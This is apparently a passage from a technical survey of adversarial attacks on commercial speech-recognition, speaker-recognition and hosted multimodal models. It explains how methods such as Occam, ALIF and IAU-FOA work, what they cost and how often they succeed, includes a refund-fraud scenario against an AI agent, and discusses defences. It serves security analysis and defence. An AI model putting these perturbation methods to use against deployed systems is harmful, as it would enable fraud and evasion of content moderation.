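Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021) add in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* that a recording may contain nearly 100,000 numbers, while the small images many researchers use contain a few thousand or fewer. But size alone can't be the main difficulty, because the 224-pixel colour image from earlier sections contains 150,528 numbers.

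The lack of feedback is a bigger obstacle. Of the five transcription services that Zheng and colleagues attacked, Google and Microsoft returned confidence scores, but Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek returned only the text. In tests reported in *PhantomSound* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023), Google's image service labelled a blend of a cat picture and a dog picture as a cat with 89 percent confidence, but Google's speech service returned no transcript for a mix of recordings of the words "stop" and "backward". An attacker who gradually changes one recording into another can therefore sometimes get responses that don't show which way to adjust the audio next.

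Guo and colleagues searched among changes to individual speech sounds instead of adding random noise. They reported needing about 300 queries, or five minutes, to make a service misrecognize a command, and about 1,500 queries to make it recognize a command they had chosen.

### Starting from success

Devil's Whisper, an attack that Yuxuan Chen and colleagues published in 2020, used a substitute model to hide spoken commands in other audio. It used the target service's confidence scores to make the substitute resemble the service, and needed about 1,500 queries. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the attack on five services with ten commands each, it succeeded 54 percent of the time. The rate was 65 percent on the two services that return scores and 47 percent on the three that do not, where the researchers had to skip a step. With only 50 attempts, that difference could be due to chance.

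Zheng and colleagues' own attack, Occam, needs only the final transcript. The attacker picks a harmless recording $x$, such as a song, and a command $t$, such as "open the door". If $f$ is the speech service, he wants the altered recording $x^*$ that solves

$$\min_{x^*}\|x^*-x\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x^*)=t$$

The attacker begins with audio that the service already transcribes as the command and moves it towards the song in small random steps. After each step he queries the service, and keeps the new version if it is closer to the song and still gives the command. The image attack that gradually turned a picture of a dog into a photograph of skiers used the same idea. Searching over all the numbers that make up the audio at once is slow, so Occam divides them into groups and improves one group at a time.

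Occam succeeded with all ten commands on each of the transcription services of Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek, using up to 30,000 queries per command, or 10,000 on Google. It also fooled speaker-recognition services from Microsoft and Jingdong in every test, with 10,000 queries for each person it impersonated. The 100 percent success rate was guaranteed, because Occam starts from an input that already succeeds and accepts only changes that keep it successful. Its improvement was in bringing the final recording closer to the harmless one. Five other attacks that work from the decision alone also scored 100 percent, but with much louder changes.

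Making a service produce any wrong transcript is much easier than making it produce a chosen one, because the change to the recording can be far smaller. After 200 queries, Occam's untargeted recordings had signal-to-noise ratios between about 29 and 40 decibels. At 29 decibels, the original recording has nearly 800 times the power of the change.

### Whether the change is small to a listener

Occam's average signal-to-noise ratio, over transcription and speaker recognition together, was 14.23 decibels. Decibels are logarithmic, so this converts to a ratio between the power of the original recording and the power of the change of

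$$10^{14.23/10}\approx 26$$

Power grows with the square of amplitude, so the change had about a fifth of the original's amplitude. For comparison, shifting every pixel value by 0.1 in a picture whose typical value is 0.5 gives a power ratio of $(0.5/0.1)^2$, or 25 to 1. Mao and colleagues found that people could sometimes see faint noise at a perturbation of 0.1. Eyes and ears work differently, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

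Zheng and colleagues asked 30 volunteers to listen to Occam's recordings at several noise levels. They counted a command as recognised if the volunteer made out more than half of it.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Power ratio | Sounded normal | Heard noise | Heard talking | Recognised after one listen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 dB | 40 to 1 | 36% | 38% | 26% | 3% |
| 14 dB | 25 to 1 | 28% | 35% | 37% | 7% |
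| 12 dB | 16 to 1 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 14% |
| 10 dB | 10 to 1 | 9% | 15% | 75% | 26% |
| 8 dB | 6 to 1 | 4% | 11% | 85% | 31% |
| 6 dB | 4 to 1 | 0% | 5% | 95% | 44% |

At Occam's average level, nearly three quarters of listeners noticed something, and more than a third heard a voice. Few could tell what the voice said, which may be enough for an attacker if nobody is listening closely. The volunteers knew they were taking part in a test, so someone half-listening to a song in a café would probably notice less.

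Results also differed widely between the services included in the average. Alibaba's transcription service accepted commands at 17.84 decibels, a power ratio of about 61 to 1, whereas Microsoft's needed a ratio of about 12 to 1. In a separate listening test, volunteers heard talking in 14 percent of the recordings made for Alibaba and 40 percent of those made for Microsoft.

### Speech that only the service understands

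Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ALIF*, greatly reduced the number of queries by distorting a synthesised command rather than hiding one in a harmless recording. They distorted it until people could no longer understand it, while checking that the service still recognised it.

A speech synthesiser converts text into a list of numbers that represents its content, then into a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time, and finally into audio. ALIF perturbs the list of numbers and blurs the spectrogram. Cheng and colleagues argue that this is efficient because a speech recogniser makes its decisions in a similar space, so a change there has more effect than the same effort applied to the raw sound.

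Researchers tested an audio attack with ten commands and two sentences on speech services from Amazon, Microsoft, iFlytek and Tencent. With the best settings, 46 of the 48 attempts (95.8 percent) succeeded. Each attempt took about 35 queries. A version that queried the service only once, to check the finished recording, succeeded about a third of the time.

Cheng and colleagues quote a price of about $1,200 for 300,000 queries to Google's speech service, or 0.4 cents each. At that rate, Occam's 30,000 queries would cost $120. ALIF used 35 queries for each version of a command, but Cheng and colleagues made ten versions and kept the best, so a fairer total for ALIF is about 350 queries, which would cost $1.40, less than a fiftieth of Occam's cost.

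These recordings are harder to hide. Twenty volunteers listened to 32 of them and tried to write down the words. On average they got 80 percent of the words wrong, but the five native English speakers got only 55 percent wrong. A native speaker would probably realise that the noise was speech and catch part of the command. The recordings also fit the definition of an adversarial example only loosely, because there is no original recording that they could be expected to match. They resemble the spam and malware in Gilmer and colleagues' list, where the attacker may send anything that carries his payload.

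Cheng and colleagues propose using their attack mainly on automatic subtitles. A person uploads a video whose soundtrack seems to stutter, as it might on a poor connection, and the platform displays an offensive sentence that nobody spoke. When they submitted recordings made for the transcription services, unchanged, to Microsoft's and iFlytek's subtitling products, 5 of 10 produced the intended text on Microsoft's and 5 of 11 on iFlytek's.

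ALIF also suggests that a more reliable service may not be safer. Cheng and colleagues tested five speech services with noisy recordings. Amazon's coped well and Google's coped worst, but Amazon's was relatively easy to attack, while they could not make good attack recordings for Google's. They hypothesize that a service that is good at understanding garbled speech will also understand a command that someone has garbled on purpose, though five services are too few to confirm this.

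### From a file to a loudspeaker

In all the speech results so far, the researchers sent audio files directly to a service. A voice assistant in a kitchen receives sound that has left a loudspeaker, bounced off the walls and passed through a microphone, and each step may destroy part of the perturbation. The attacker also usually can't query the assistant automatically.

Zheng and colleagues built a second attack for this setting, NI-Occam, which makes no queries. They computed its recordings on Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser, and blended features of the real spoken command into music. The recordings worked 52 percent of the time when played from about 15 centimetres away in a quiet laboratory, with up to three tries per command. Siri, Cortana and iFlytek's assistant each accepted six of the ten commands, and Google Assistant and Amazon Echo each accepted four. The rate for Echo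 and Siri fell to 20 percent in a noisy café at 50 centimetres.

A version of ALIF for loudspeakers used about 400 queries per recording. At 15 centimetres, with up to ten tries each, it worked for 8 of 10 commands on an Echo and 7 of 12 on Cortana. Cheng and colleagues then moved the loudspeaker away. They used one setting of the attack, which had produced seven working recordings for Amazon's service and seven for Microsoft's, and played each set to that company's device:

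| Distance and room | Echo | Cortana |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm, bedroom | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| 50 cm, bedroom | 3 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 2 m, bedroom | 1 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 2 m, meeting room | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The researchers played the sound through the same portable loudspeaker each time. Results with two other loudspeakers varied a good deal, and one of them got 4 of 7 commands through to the Echo at two metres. In general, though, an attack has a fair chance of working when the loudspeaker is next to the device and usually fails from across the room.

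### How long the results last

A published attack may have stopped working because the provider changed its models. Zheng and colleagues tried FakeBob, an earlier attack on speaker recognition, with 200 recordings per test. None fooled Microsoft's services into accepting a chosen speaker, and only 2 fooled Jingdong's. The researchers suggest that Microsoft had upgraded its models. They also report that the Devil's Whisper attack had failed against newer versions of Siri.

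On 1 October 2022, Cheng and colleagues collected 50 to 100 working ALIF recordings for each service, and they retested them three months later. All of them still worked on Amazon. The rate was 94 percent on Tencent, 92 percent on Microsoft and 74 percent on iFlytek, and it did not change in three more checks over the next two weeks. Three months is a short time in the life of a hosted service, but it is long enough for an attacker to use a recording many times. The result doesn't show that ALIF's recordings last longer than those of other attacks, because the researchers did not retest any others over the same period.

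An upgrade can also stop a stored recording from working even if the method that produced it still works. If a new recording costs $1.40, an attacker can make another. Upgrades hinder attacks such as Devil's Whisper more, because the attacker would have to train the substitute model again.

The query attack that Liu and colleagues reported in January 2026 worked on commercial services, which suggests that image classifiers are still vulnerable. The providers of the detectors that Li and colleagues tested in 2019 have had seven years to replace their models, so the old success rates and the old misses on unaltered images are weak evidence about the current versions. The speech results are also several years old. It is therefore unknown how vulnerable these detectors, transcription services and speaker-recognition services are now. Some customers have also moved from these single-purpose services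 to multimodal models, which accept the same pictures and recordings.

### Which deployments are most exposed

The old tests are more useful for judging kinds of deployment than particular products. A deployment's exposure depends mainly on who controls the input and on the consequences of an error, which don't change when a provider installs a new model.

| Deployment | Who controls the input | Strongest evidence from commercial services | What an error can cause |
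|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | Anyone who uploads a file | Repeated successes, some with fewer than ten queries | A banned picture stays online until someone removes it |
| Remote identity checks | The person claiming the identity | Speaker recognition accepted impostors in every Occam test, from files | A stranger gets into someone's account |
| Document reading | Whoever sends the document | Google read text that people overlooked in most of 40 images | The company pays the wrong sum or records a false fact |
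| Voice commands | Anyone who can play sound near the device | About half of commands accepted at 15 cm, fewer at a distance | A device unlocks a door or sends a message |

Attackers are most likely to target content moderation. They send the picture as a file, so only resizing and compression can alter its pixels before the service classifies it. Any wrong label that lets the picture through is enough, and attackers can often try another picture if the first one fails. Borkar and Chen's patches show that they don't need any technical skill. Each error usually does limited harm because other users can report the picture, but some material does serious harm even if it is online for only an hour.

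Remote identity checks attract fewer attackers, but a single error can cost a customer his savings. An attacker has the same control as in Occam's tests if an app accepts an uploaded recording, but a telephone line makes the attack harder. Zheng and colleagues found that none of Occam's recordings worked after they reduced the audio to 12,000 samples a second and restored it, and a traditional telephone call carries only 8,000. They add that an attacker who knew the rates could allow for them. An impostor also needs a targeted attack, and a bank can lock an account after a few failures. He may do better with a deepfake, as the tax fraud described earlier suggests.

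The risk to document reading may be the most underrated of the four. The sender is allowed to send the document, and the company expects to act on it, often without anyone checking it. There is little evidence from commercial services, but adding near-invisible text takes no special skill, and a wrong payment can be large. An independent check before payment removes much of the risk, as in the invoice example.

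For most households, attacks through voice commands are the lowest priority. The attacker needs a loudspeaker close to the device when nobody is paying attention, and anyone who could arrange that could often just speak the command. Guo and colleagues describe a stealthier attack, in which a hidden loudspeaker plays the perturbation while the owner is giving a command. Because a real person is speaking, the attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against three systems designed to tell people from loudspeakers. It still requires hidden equipment in the owner's home or office. The risk is greater where a device opens doors or makes payments without asking for confirmation, especially in a shop or hotel lobby open to strangers.

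## How hosted multimodal models fare

A customer who replaces an image classifier with a hosted multimodal model gets sentences instead of labels, and can ask about details such as whether a parcel is torn. The model still has to turn the picture into numbers before it can answer, and an attacker can aim a perturbation at that step. In the experiments described here, the perturbation makes the model describe something that the picture doesn't show. (Attackers also use altered pictures to get harmful answers out of a model, but that is a separate problem.)

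### From pixels to a sentence

The usual design has three parts. The first is an image encoder such as CLIP, which cuts the picture into square patches. A 224 × 224 pixel picture cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 768 numbers each. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes the vectors through many layers that mix in information from the other patches. It outputs one vector per patch and usually one more that summarises the whole picture.

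The second part, a much smaller network called the projector, converts the patch vectors into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words. The third part, the language model, receives these vectors together with those of the customer's question and writes its answer from both.

The language model receives a picture only as vectors from an image encoder. If an altered photograph of a dog produces nearly the same vectors as a photograph of a bus, the language model has hardly any evidence of a dog. The attacker therefore uses public encoders, as described earlier, to alter his picture so that its vectors nearly match those of a photograph of whatever he wants the model to describe.

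Early versions of this attack matched only the summary vectors, which leave out much of the detail. IAU-FOA, the attack in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, also matches parts of the pictures. It sorts each picture's patch vectors into ten clusters and averages each cluster. Let $a_0$ be the summary vector of the altered picture and $a_1,\dots,a_{10}$ its cluster averages, and let $b_0,\dots,b_{10}$ be the same for the target. For each encoder, the attack lowers

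$$\big[1-\cos(a_0,b_0)\big] + 2\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} Q_{ij}\,\big[1-\cos(a_i,b_j)\big]$$

The weights $Q_{ij}$ sum to one and are largest for pairs of clusters that are already similar, wherever they lie in the two images. This keeps the attack from, for example, turning a patch of sky into a wheel just because the target image has a wheel in the same corner.

The attack combines this loss over five public encoders, three of them versions of CLIP, and takes 300 small gradient steps, changing no pixel value by more than 16/255. At each step it averages the gradient over five copies of the picture with different brightness and colour balance, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on exact pixel values. The full method averaged a success rate of 85.5 percent across six hosted models, compared with 69.2 percent without cluster matching and 67.5 percent without the changes in brightness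 and colour.

The number of encoders an attack uses matters even more. FRA-Attack, from *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, normally uses three versions of CLIP and succeeded 44.5 percent of the time on GPT-5.4, 76.8 percent on Claude Opus 4.6 and 50.8 percent on Gemini 3 Flash. With only one version, the rates fell to 6, 23 and 14 percent.

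### Success rates in 2026

Most of the 2026 experiments work the same way. The researchers take 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and pair each with a target image, an everyday scene from a large public collection. They compute the perturbations without querying the hosted model. Then they ask the model to describe each altered photograph in a short sentence, and count the attack as a success if that description is close enough to the model's description of the target.

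The table shows results for IAU-FOA and for MPCAttack, an attack published in March 2026, on the same 1,000 pairs. The researchers tested the three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026.

| Hosted model | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
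| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

These rates are remarkable for targeted attacks made without any feedback from the model. Mao and colleagues' attacks made hosted image classifiers return the same wrong label as the substitute model 10 percent of the time or less on average, although they defined success differently.

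PRAF-Attack, from *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, also matches vectors from the encoders' middle layers. It starts with a coarse version of the target and adds detail later. It succeeded 69.2 percent of the time on "Claude 4.6" and 76.5 percent on "Claude 4.7". The paper gives only these version numbers, which Anthropic uses for models of different sizes, such as Opus and Sonnet. The ambiguity may not matter much for 4.6, since FRA-Attack had similar success on Opus 4.6 (76.8 percent) and Sonnet 4.6 (72.9 percent). But the higher rate on 4.7 could be due to a different model size rather than the newer version.

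The measurements seem repeatable. All three papers reran M-Attack, a 2025 attack, on GPT-5.4 and got success rates of 21.9, 23.0 and 23.4 percent, though they used much the same pictures and the same scoring method.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports the highest success rates, from a test on 100 pairs. The method covers parts of a picture one at a time, observes how a multimodal model's description changes, and concentrates the perturbation on the parts that affect the description most. One version runs this analysis on the openly available model Qwen3-VL and never queries the target. It succeeded 93 percent of the time on GPT-5, 81 percent on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other version runs the analysis on the hosted model itself, using 121 queries per picture, and reached 97, 85 and 70 percent. With 100 pairs, a gain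 of four to six points could be chance. An attacker may therefore lose little by using the first version, which leaves nothing in the provider's logs until he submits the finished picture.

Their figures are hard to compare with the others because they used a more lenient definition of success. They report that an older attack, FOA-Attack, worked only 20 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas the papers on IAU-FOA and FRA-Attack report 47.4 and 49.2 percent for the same attack under a stricter definition, which should give a lower rate. The teams must have run the older attack differently, or the difference in prompts had a large effect, so the new method's advantage on Claude may be smaller than it looks.

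### How another model scores the descriptions

There are tens of thousands of descriptions, too many to read by hand, so the researchers use a language model, GPT-4o, as a judge. The hosted model describes both the altered picture and the target. GPT-4o is given only these two descriptions and rates their similarity from 0 to 1. Under the instructions for PRAF-Attack and IAU-FOA, it should ignore fine details, give 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions of the same subject "but different perspectives or missing details", and give 1 to near-identical ones. Both papers count a score of 0.5 as a success, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy count 0.3, which those instructions describe as related but not highly similar.

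The choice of threshold changes the results enormously. This table gives the success rates of PRAF-Attack on the same 1,000 pairs at five thresholds.

| Hosted model | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 81.4% | 73.7% | 54.3% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 40.8% | 31.8% | 17.7% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81.3% | 58.1% | 49.0% | 29.9% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 70.2% | 50.5% | 41.3% | 25.5% | 7.9% |
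| Claude 4.6 | 69.2% | 51.4% | 41.9% | 25.0% | 9.0% |
| Claude 4.7 | 76.5% | 60.0% | 49.6% | 30.7% | 9.5% |
| Average | 75.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% | 30.5% | 9.6% |

On GPT-5.4, the same attack succeeds three times in five or three times in a hundred, depending on where the researchers draw the line.

A generous judge does not fully explain the rates at 0.5. COA, a weak attack from 2025, averaged 0.1 percent over six hosted models in the IAU-FOA tests, so unrelated pictures almost never pass by accident. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also had people check 300 samples, and they agreed with the judge 93.7 percent of the time, compared with about two thirds expected by chance. That check used a threshold of 0.3, so it is weaker evidence that the judge can distinguish a 0.6 from a 0.8.

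The rates at 0.9, on the other hand, may understate the attack's strength. Two accurate descriptions of the same photograph can mention different things, and might also score below 0.9. Without knowing how often that happens, nobody can tell how much of the drop to 9.6 percent comes from the attack rather than from ordinary variation in wording.

The attacker can usually make the model describe the target's general subject, but seldom its details. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy checked whether the model's description contained or implied three keywords that characterise the target. In the version of the attack with queries, GPT-5's description matched at least one keyword for 91 percent of the pictures, at least two for 39 percent, and all three for 22 percent.

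### When a partly wrong description is enough

Whether that is good enough for the attacker depends on what the customer uses the description to decide. A shop that sorts second-hand goods by type needs only the main subject, so a picture with a score of 0.5 may already end up in the wrong category. An insurer checking which car door is dented needs a detail, so the rates at 0.8 or 0.9 are probably a better guide.

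None of these rates measure how well an attack evades content moderation, where the attacker only needs the filter to miss the prohibited content. A description of "a man with a rifle beside a bus" would alert the filter, but it could still earn a fair score for similarity to a target photograph of a bus, because the judge's instructions allow extra information that does not contradict the other description. A sentence of 20 or 25 words has little room for two subjects, so a high score probably does mean that the original subject has mostly disappeared. But a filter can query the model directly about whether the picture contains a weapon, and the model might answer correctly even after leaving the weapon out of a short description. A perturbation may also hide the rifle without making the model describe a bus.

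PRAF-Attack works poorly when the target image contains dense text and the original image has strong textures, such as bold black and white patterns. A fraudster who wants a model to read one receipt as another would probably do better with the faint printed text that Borkar and Chen used.

### Whether the change shows, and what survives compression

A limit of 16/255 allows each pixel value to change by up to 16 steps on the usual scale of 256. That is twice the limit in the Robust-LLaVA tests described earlier. PRAF-Attack's pictures had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 28.2 decibels, which means a typical change of about 10 steps per pixel value by the formula in the last section. The pictures by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy averaged 30.2 decibels, or about 8 steps.

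The papers describe such changes as subtle or imperceptible, which is probably too generous. A change of this size can disappear in grass or fur, but it may appear as a faint mottled texture on a plain wall or a clear sky. Someone glancing at the picture would still see the original subject and might blame the texture on a cheap camera, which is enough for most fraud. An attacker who needs a cleaner picture has to make smaller changes, which work less well.

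Pictures also go through ordinary processing before they reach a model. The IAU-FOA researchers tested several kinds of processing on six hosted models, using 100 pairs.

| Processing before the hosted model | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 80.3% |
| Reducing each colour value to 4 bits | 77.8% |
| Replacing each pixel with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood | 60.5% |

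A website's default compression would therefore stop few of these pictures. However, the absolute rates are probably too high. Without any processing, the attack averaged 75.0 percent on the same six models over the full set of 1,000 pairs, about ten points lower than on the 100 pairs. MPCAttack also did about ten points better on the 100 pairs, which suggests that they were easier than average. The researchers had also used 100 pairs to choose the attack's settings.

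Compression made a bigger difference in the tests of PRAF-Attack, which used four openly available models, lowering the average success rate from 88.6 to 70.1 percent. The effect varied by model, so a customer can't assume that a result for one applies to another. The rate fell from 86.0 to 58.5 percent on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model, but only from 88.6 to 81.2 percent on a version of LLaVA.

Neither set of tests includes resizing. All the images were 224 pixels on a side, but phone photographs are several thousand pixels wide, and a service may shrink them before its encoder processes them. An attacker would have to account for the shrinking when computing the perturbation, or submit a small image if the service accepts one. How much resizing would reduce the attacker's success is an open question, and it matters for any product that takes photographs directly from customers' phones.

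### Newer models and longer reasoning

OpenAI's newer models are harder to fool with a given attack. PRAF-Attack succeeded 92.5 percent of the time on GPT-4o and 60.8 percent on GPT-5.4. In the same tests, M-Attack's success rate fell from 68.1 to 23.0 percent. The GPT-5.6 models resisted both attacks in the first table better than GPT-5.5 did. Claude Opus 5 did slightly better than Opus 4.8, but Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash.

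Attackers have kept up with new models so far. M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 68.1 percent, and IAU-FOA's on GPT-5.4 was almost the same, at 67.2 percent. By October 2026, it was clear that M-Attack's failure on a new model early that year did not mean the problem was going away.

Nobody outside the companies knows why the newer models do better. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.6 to resist attacks, or it may have switched to an encoder that happens to differ more from the public ones. The second explanation would be less reassuring, because an attacker could raise the success rate again by finding a closer substitute. An experiment in the PRAF-Attack paper gives this worry some support. The researchers added two encoders, one of them from a small InternVL3 model, to M-Attack's usual three. The attack's success on a much larger InternVL3 model rose by 23 points, compared with 7 to 12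 points on five other models. One of those five belonged to the next InternVL generation, though, so an encoder from a closely related model is not always a good substitute.

Letting a model reason before it answers made little difference to FRA-Attack's success rate. The rate was 46.1 percent with reasoning and 44.5 percent without it on GPT-5.4, 74.0 and 76.8 percent on Claude Opus 4.6, and 51.0 and 50.8 percent on Gemini 3 Flash. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also found a small difference on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 60 percent in extended thinking mode and 64 percent otherwise. This would make sense if the damage happens in the encoder, because the model would then be reasoning about vectors that already represent the wrong scene and could not recover the right ones by reasoning longer.

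But these tests only asked the model to describe an image and gave it nothing to compare the image with. Reasoning might help if the model also had an order record or a second photograph that could contradict the image. Many commercial uses resemble that situation, but the experiments do not cover it.

### A refund decided from a photograph

Suppose a shop lets an AI agent approve refunds below 50 dollars. A customer says a kettle arrived broken and uploads a photograph. A hosted multimodal model receives the photograph and the order, and checks whether the photograph shows the ordered product and whether the product is damaged. If both checks pass, the agent pays the refund.

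A fraudster has received an intact kettle and wants to keep it and get a refund. He photographs it, finds a picture of an otherwise identical kettle with a crack to use as the target, and computes a perturbation for his photo. He controls the file and the shop relies on the model's answer, so a successful attack would clearly breach output integrity.

The published success rates don't show how likely that is. In the experiments, the original and target images usually showed quite different things, and an attack succeeded if the model's description conveyed the target's subject. Here the subject stays the same, and the attack only has to make the agent report a crack. The judge would probably score descriptions of an intact and a cracked kettle above 0.5 even without an attack. The fraudster's image starts close to its target, which helps him, but he needs the kind of detail that the attacks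 tend to miss. A test of this risk would have to count how often the agent's answer about damage changes.

The higher thresholds give a range for the shop's risk. If the shop blocks an account after three rejected claims, and each attempt is independent and works with probability $s$, the fraudster gets at least one refund with probability $1-(1-s)^3$. With the PRAF-Attack averages from the table above as $s$, this probability is 26 percent at the 0.9 threshold, 66 percent at 0.8 and 98 percent at 0.5. The shop's actual risk depends on which threshold best matches a change from "intact" to "cracked".

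An attacker who guesses which hosted model a shop's agent uses can test pictures through his own account with the provider and send the shop only one that works. Generating a picture with PRAF-Attack takes about 109 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, so even at a success rate of one in ten he would need about 20 minutes of computing for each working picture. However, he doesn't know how the shop words its questions to the model, and a picture that works with his wording may fail with the shop's.

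A perturbation is still an odd choice for this fraud. The fraudster could copy a photograph of a cracked kettle from the internet, or have an image generator add a crack to a photograph of his own kettle. Either would take a minute and would also convince an employee, while the perturbed photograph works only on the model. In the invoice example the altered scan made the records look honest, but here the altered photograph is evidence against the claim, because anyone who opens it later sees an intact kettle. The fraudster can say that he sent a true photograph and that the agent made a mistake, which may protect him once or twice.

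Perturbing a photograph becomes more attractive to the fraudster if the shop starts to search for copied photographs and screen for generated ones, because a perturbed picture of his own kettle is neither. If nobody reviews small refunds after payment, the evidence in the file does him no harm. Perturbation becomes less attractive if the shop's app takes the photograph itself and sends it directly. Unless he tampers with the app, he then can't set the pixel values and has to make the perturbation work through a camera, perhaps by photographing a screen or a print, which may be harder than actually cracking the kettle.

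## What providers and their customers can do

Only the provider can change the weights of a ready-made model, so the provider has to make the model itself harder to fool. Customers can limit the damage when the model is fooled. Defences inside the model have improved a good deal since 2017, but they protect against smaller perturbations than attackers now use against hosted multimodal models.

### Training on adversarial examples

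Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss even after an attacker has altered each image as harmfully as the rules allow:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{z\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+z,\,y)\Big]$$

The maximum inside the brackets is the problem an attacker solves, and the developer approximates it with projected gradient descent. For each batch of images, the computer attacks the current network, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered images correctly. This adjustment makes the old perturbations out of date, so the computer has to calculate new ones for the next batch.

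Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Developers can reduce this on large image collections by using fewer attack steps, as *Generalist++* (2025) did by using three instead of ten. But robust models also need more data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. An ordinary run might show a network the 50,000 real training images 200 times each, for a total of 10 million views. The robust model's training would then involve 30 times as many views and take 270 times as much computation, not counting the extra computation for its larger network.

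Researchers compare the results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. It uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, and records each model's robust accuracy, the share of test images it still labels correctly under attack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, set the leaders beside the best ordinary models:

| Images | Allowed change | Most robust model, no attack | Most robust model, under attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
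|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Max norm 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean norm 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Max norm 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | Max norm 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The ImageNet figures mean that an attacker with full knowledge of the model can make it misclassify about one in five of the pictures it would otherwise get right. An ordinary network would get almost none right under the same attack, so the gain is large. The leaderboard may lag behind the research, since its newest model dates from 2024. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, from 2025, reports 71.5 percent on ImageNet under AutoAttack, though differences in the test conditions could explain part of the improvement.

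The limit of 4/255 matters more to a provider than a difference of a few points on the leaderboard. The recent attacks on hosted multimodal models changed pixel values by up to 16/255, four times as much, and these scores don't measure how well a model withstands changes that large.

The last column overstates how much accuracy is lost to robustness, because the best ordinary models often also have better designs. When Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet models with ordinary ones of the same design, the robust ones were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. Under Raff and colleagues' cost model, if one input in a hundred is an attack, that loss is worth accepting only when an adversarial error costs at least 11 times as much as an ordinary one. This may be the case for a bank but is not for a photo-sorting site. Malik and colleagues achieved robustness with almost no loss of accuracy,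 as described earlier, but they used much larger training runs and a different task.

More computing power alone is unlikely to make models fully robust. From many training runs, Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that accuracy on adversarially altered CIFAR-10 images would level off near 90 percent. Reaching that level with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre processors. People also scored about 90 percent on the altered images in a small test. In a picture 32 pixels wide, changing pixel values by up to 8/255 of their range can turn a horse into something people no longer call a horse. The result is no longer an adversarial example by the definition used here, so a perfect score on this benchmark would be the wrong goal.

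A model can also resist small perturbations and still classify images quite differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Other people's majority choice predicted a person's answer at least 85 percent of the time. Each robust model predicted it only about half the time, no better than chance, on the pictures made to produce a disagreement between it and another model. The researchers had searched for disagreements, so the models would do much better on ordinary images. But a spammer who designs an image from scratch is also searching for disagreements, and the researchers' search needed only the models' scores, which some hosted services return.

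### Cleaning the picture first

A provider can also process each picture before the model receives it, without changing the model itself. Simple methods blur the image or reduce the number of colours. A more complex method, called purification, uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. The service adds noise to the picture, which masks much of the perturbation, and the diffusion model then removes the noise to produce a clean version.

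In 2020, Goodman and colleagues recommended that cloud services combine blurring with adversarial training. Their combination of filters and extra training raised the share of pictures that the model handled correctly from 50 to 95 percent for speckled pictures and from 70 to 80 percent for rotated ones. The edits were not adjusted in response to the defence. In a separate test, blurring cut the accuracy of an ordinary Inception v3 classifier from 77 to 20 percent, so a provider that blurs every upload would have to train its model on blurred pictures first.

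An attacker who knows about the cleaning step can include it in the calculation. If $T$ is random, as in purification, he runs it $K$ times and follows the average gradient:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_z L\big(\theta,\,T_k(x+z),\,y\big)$$

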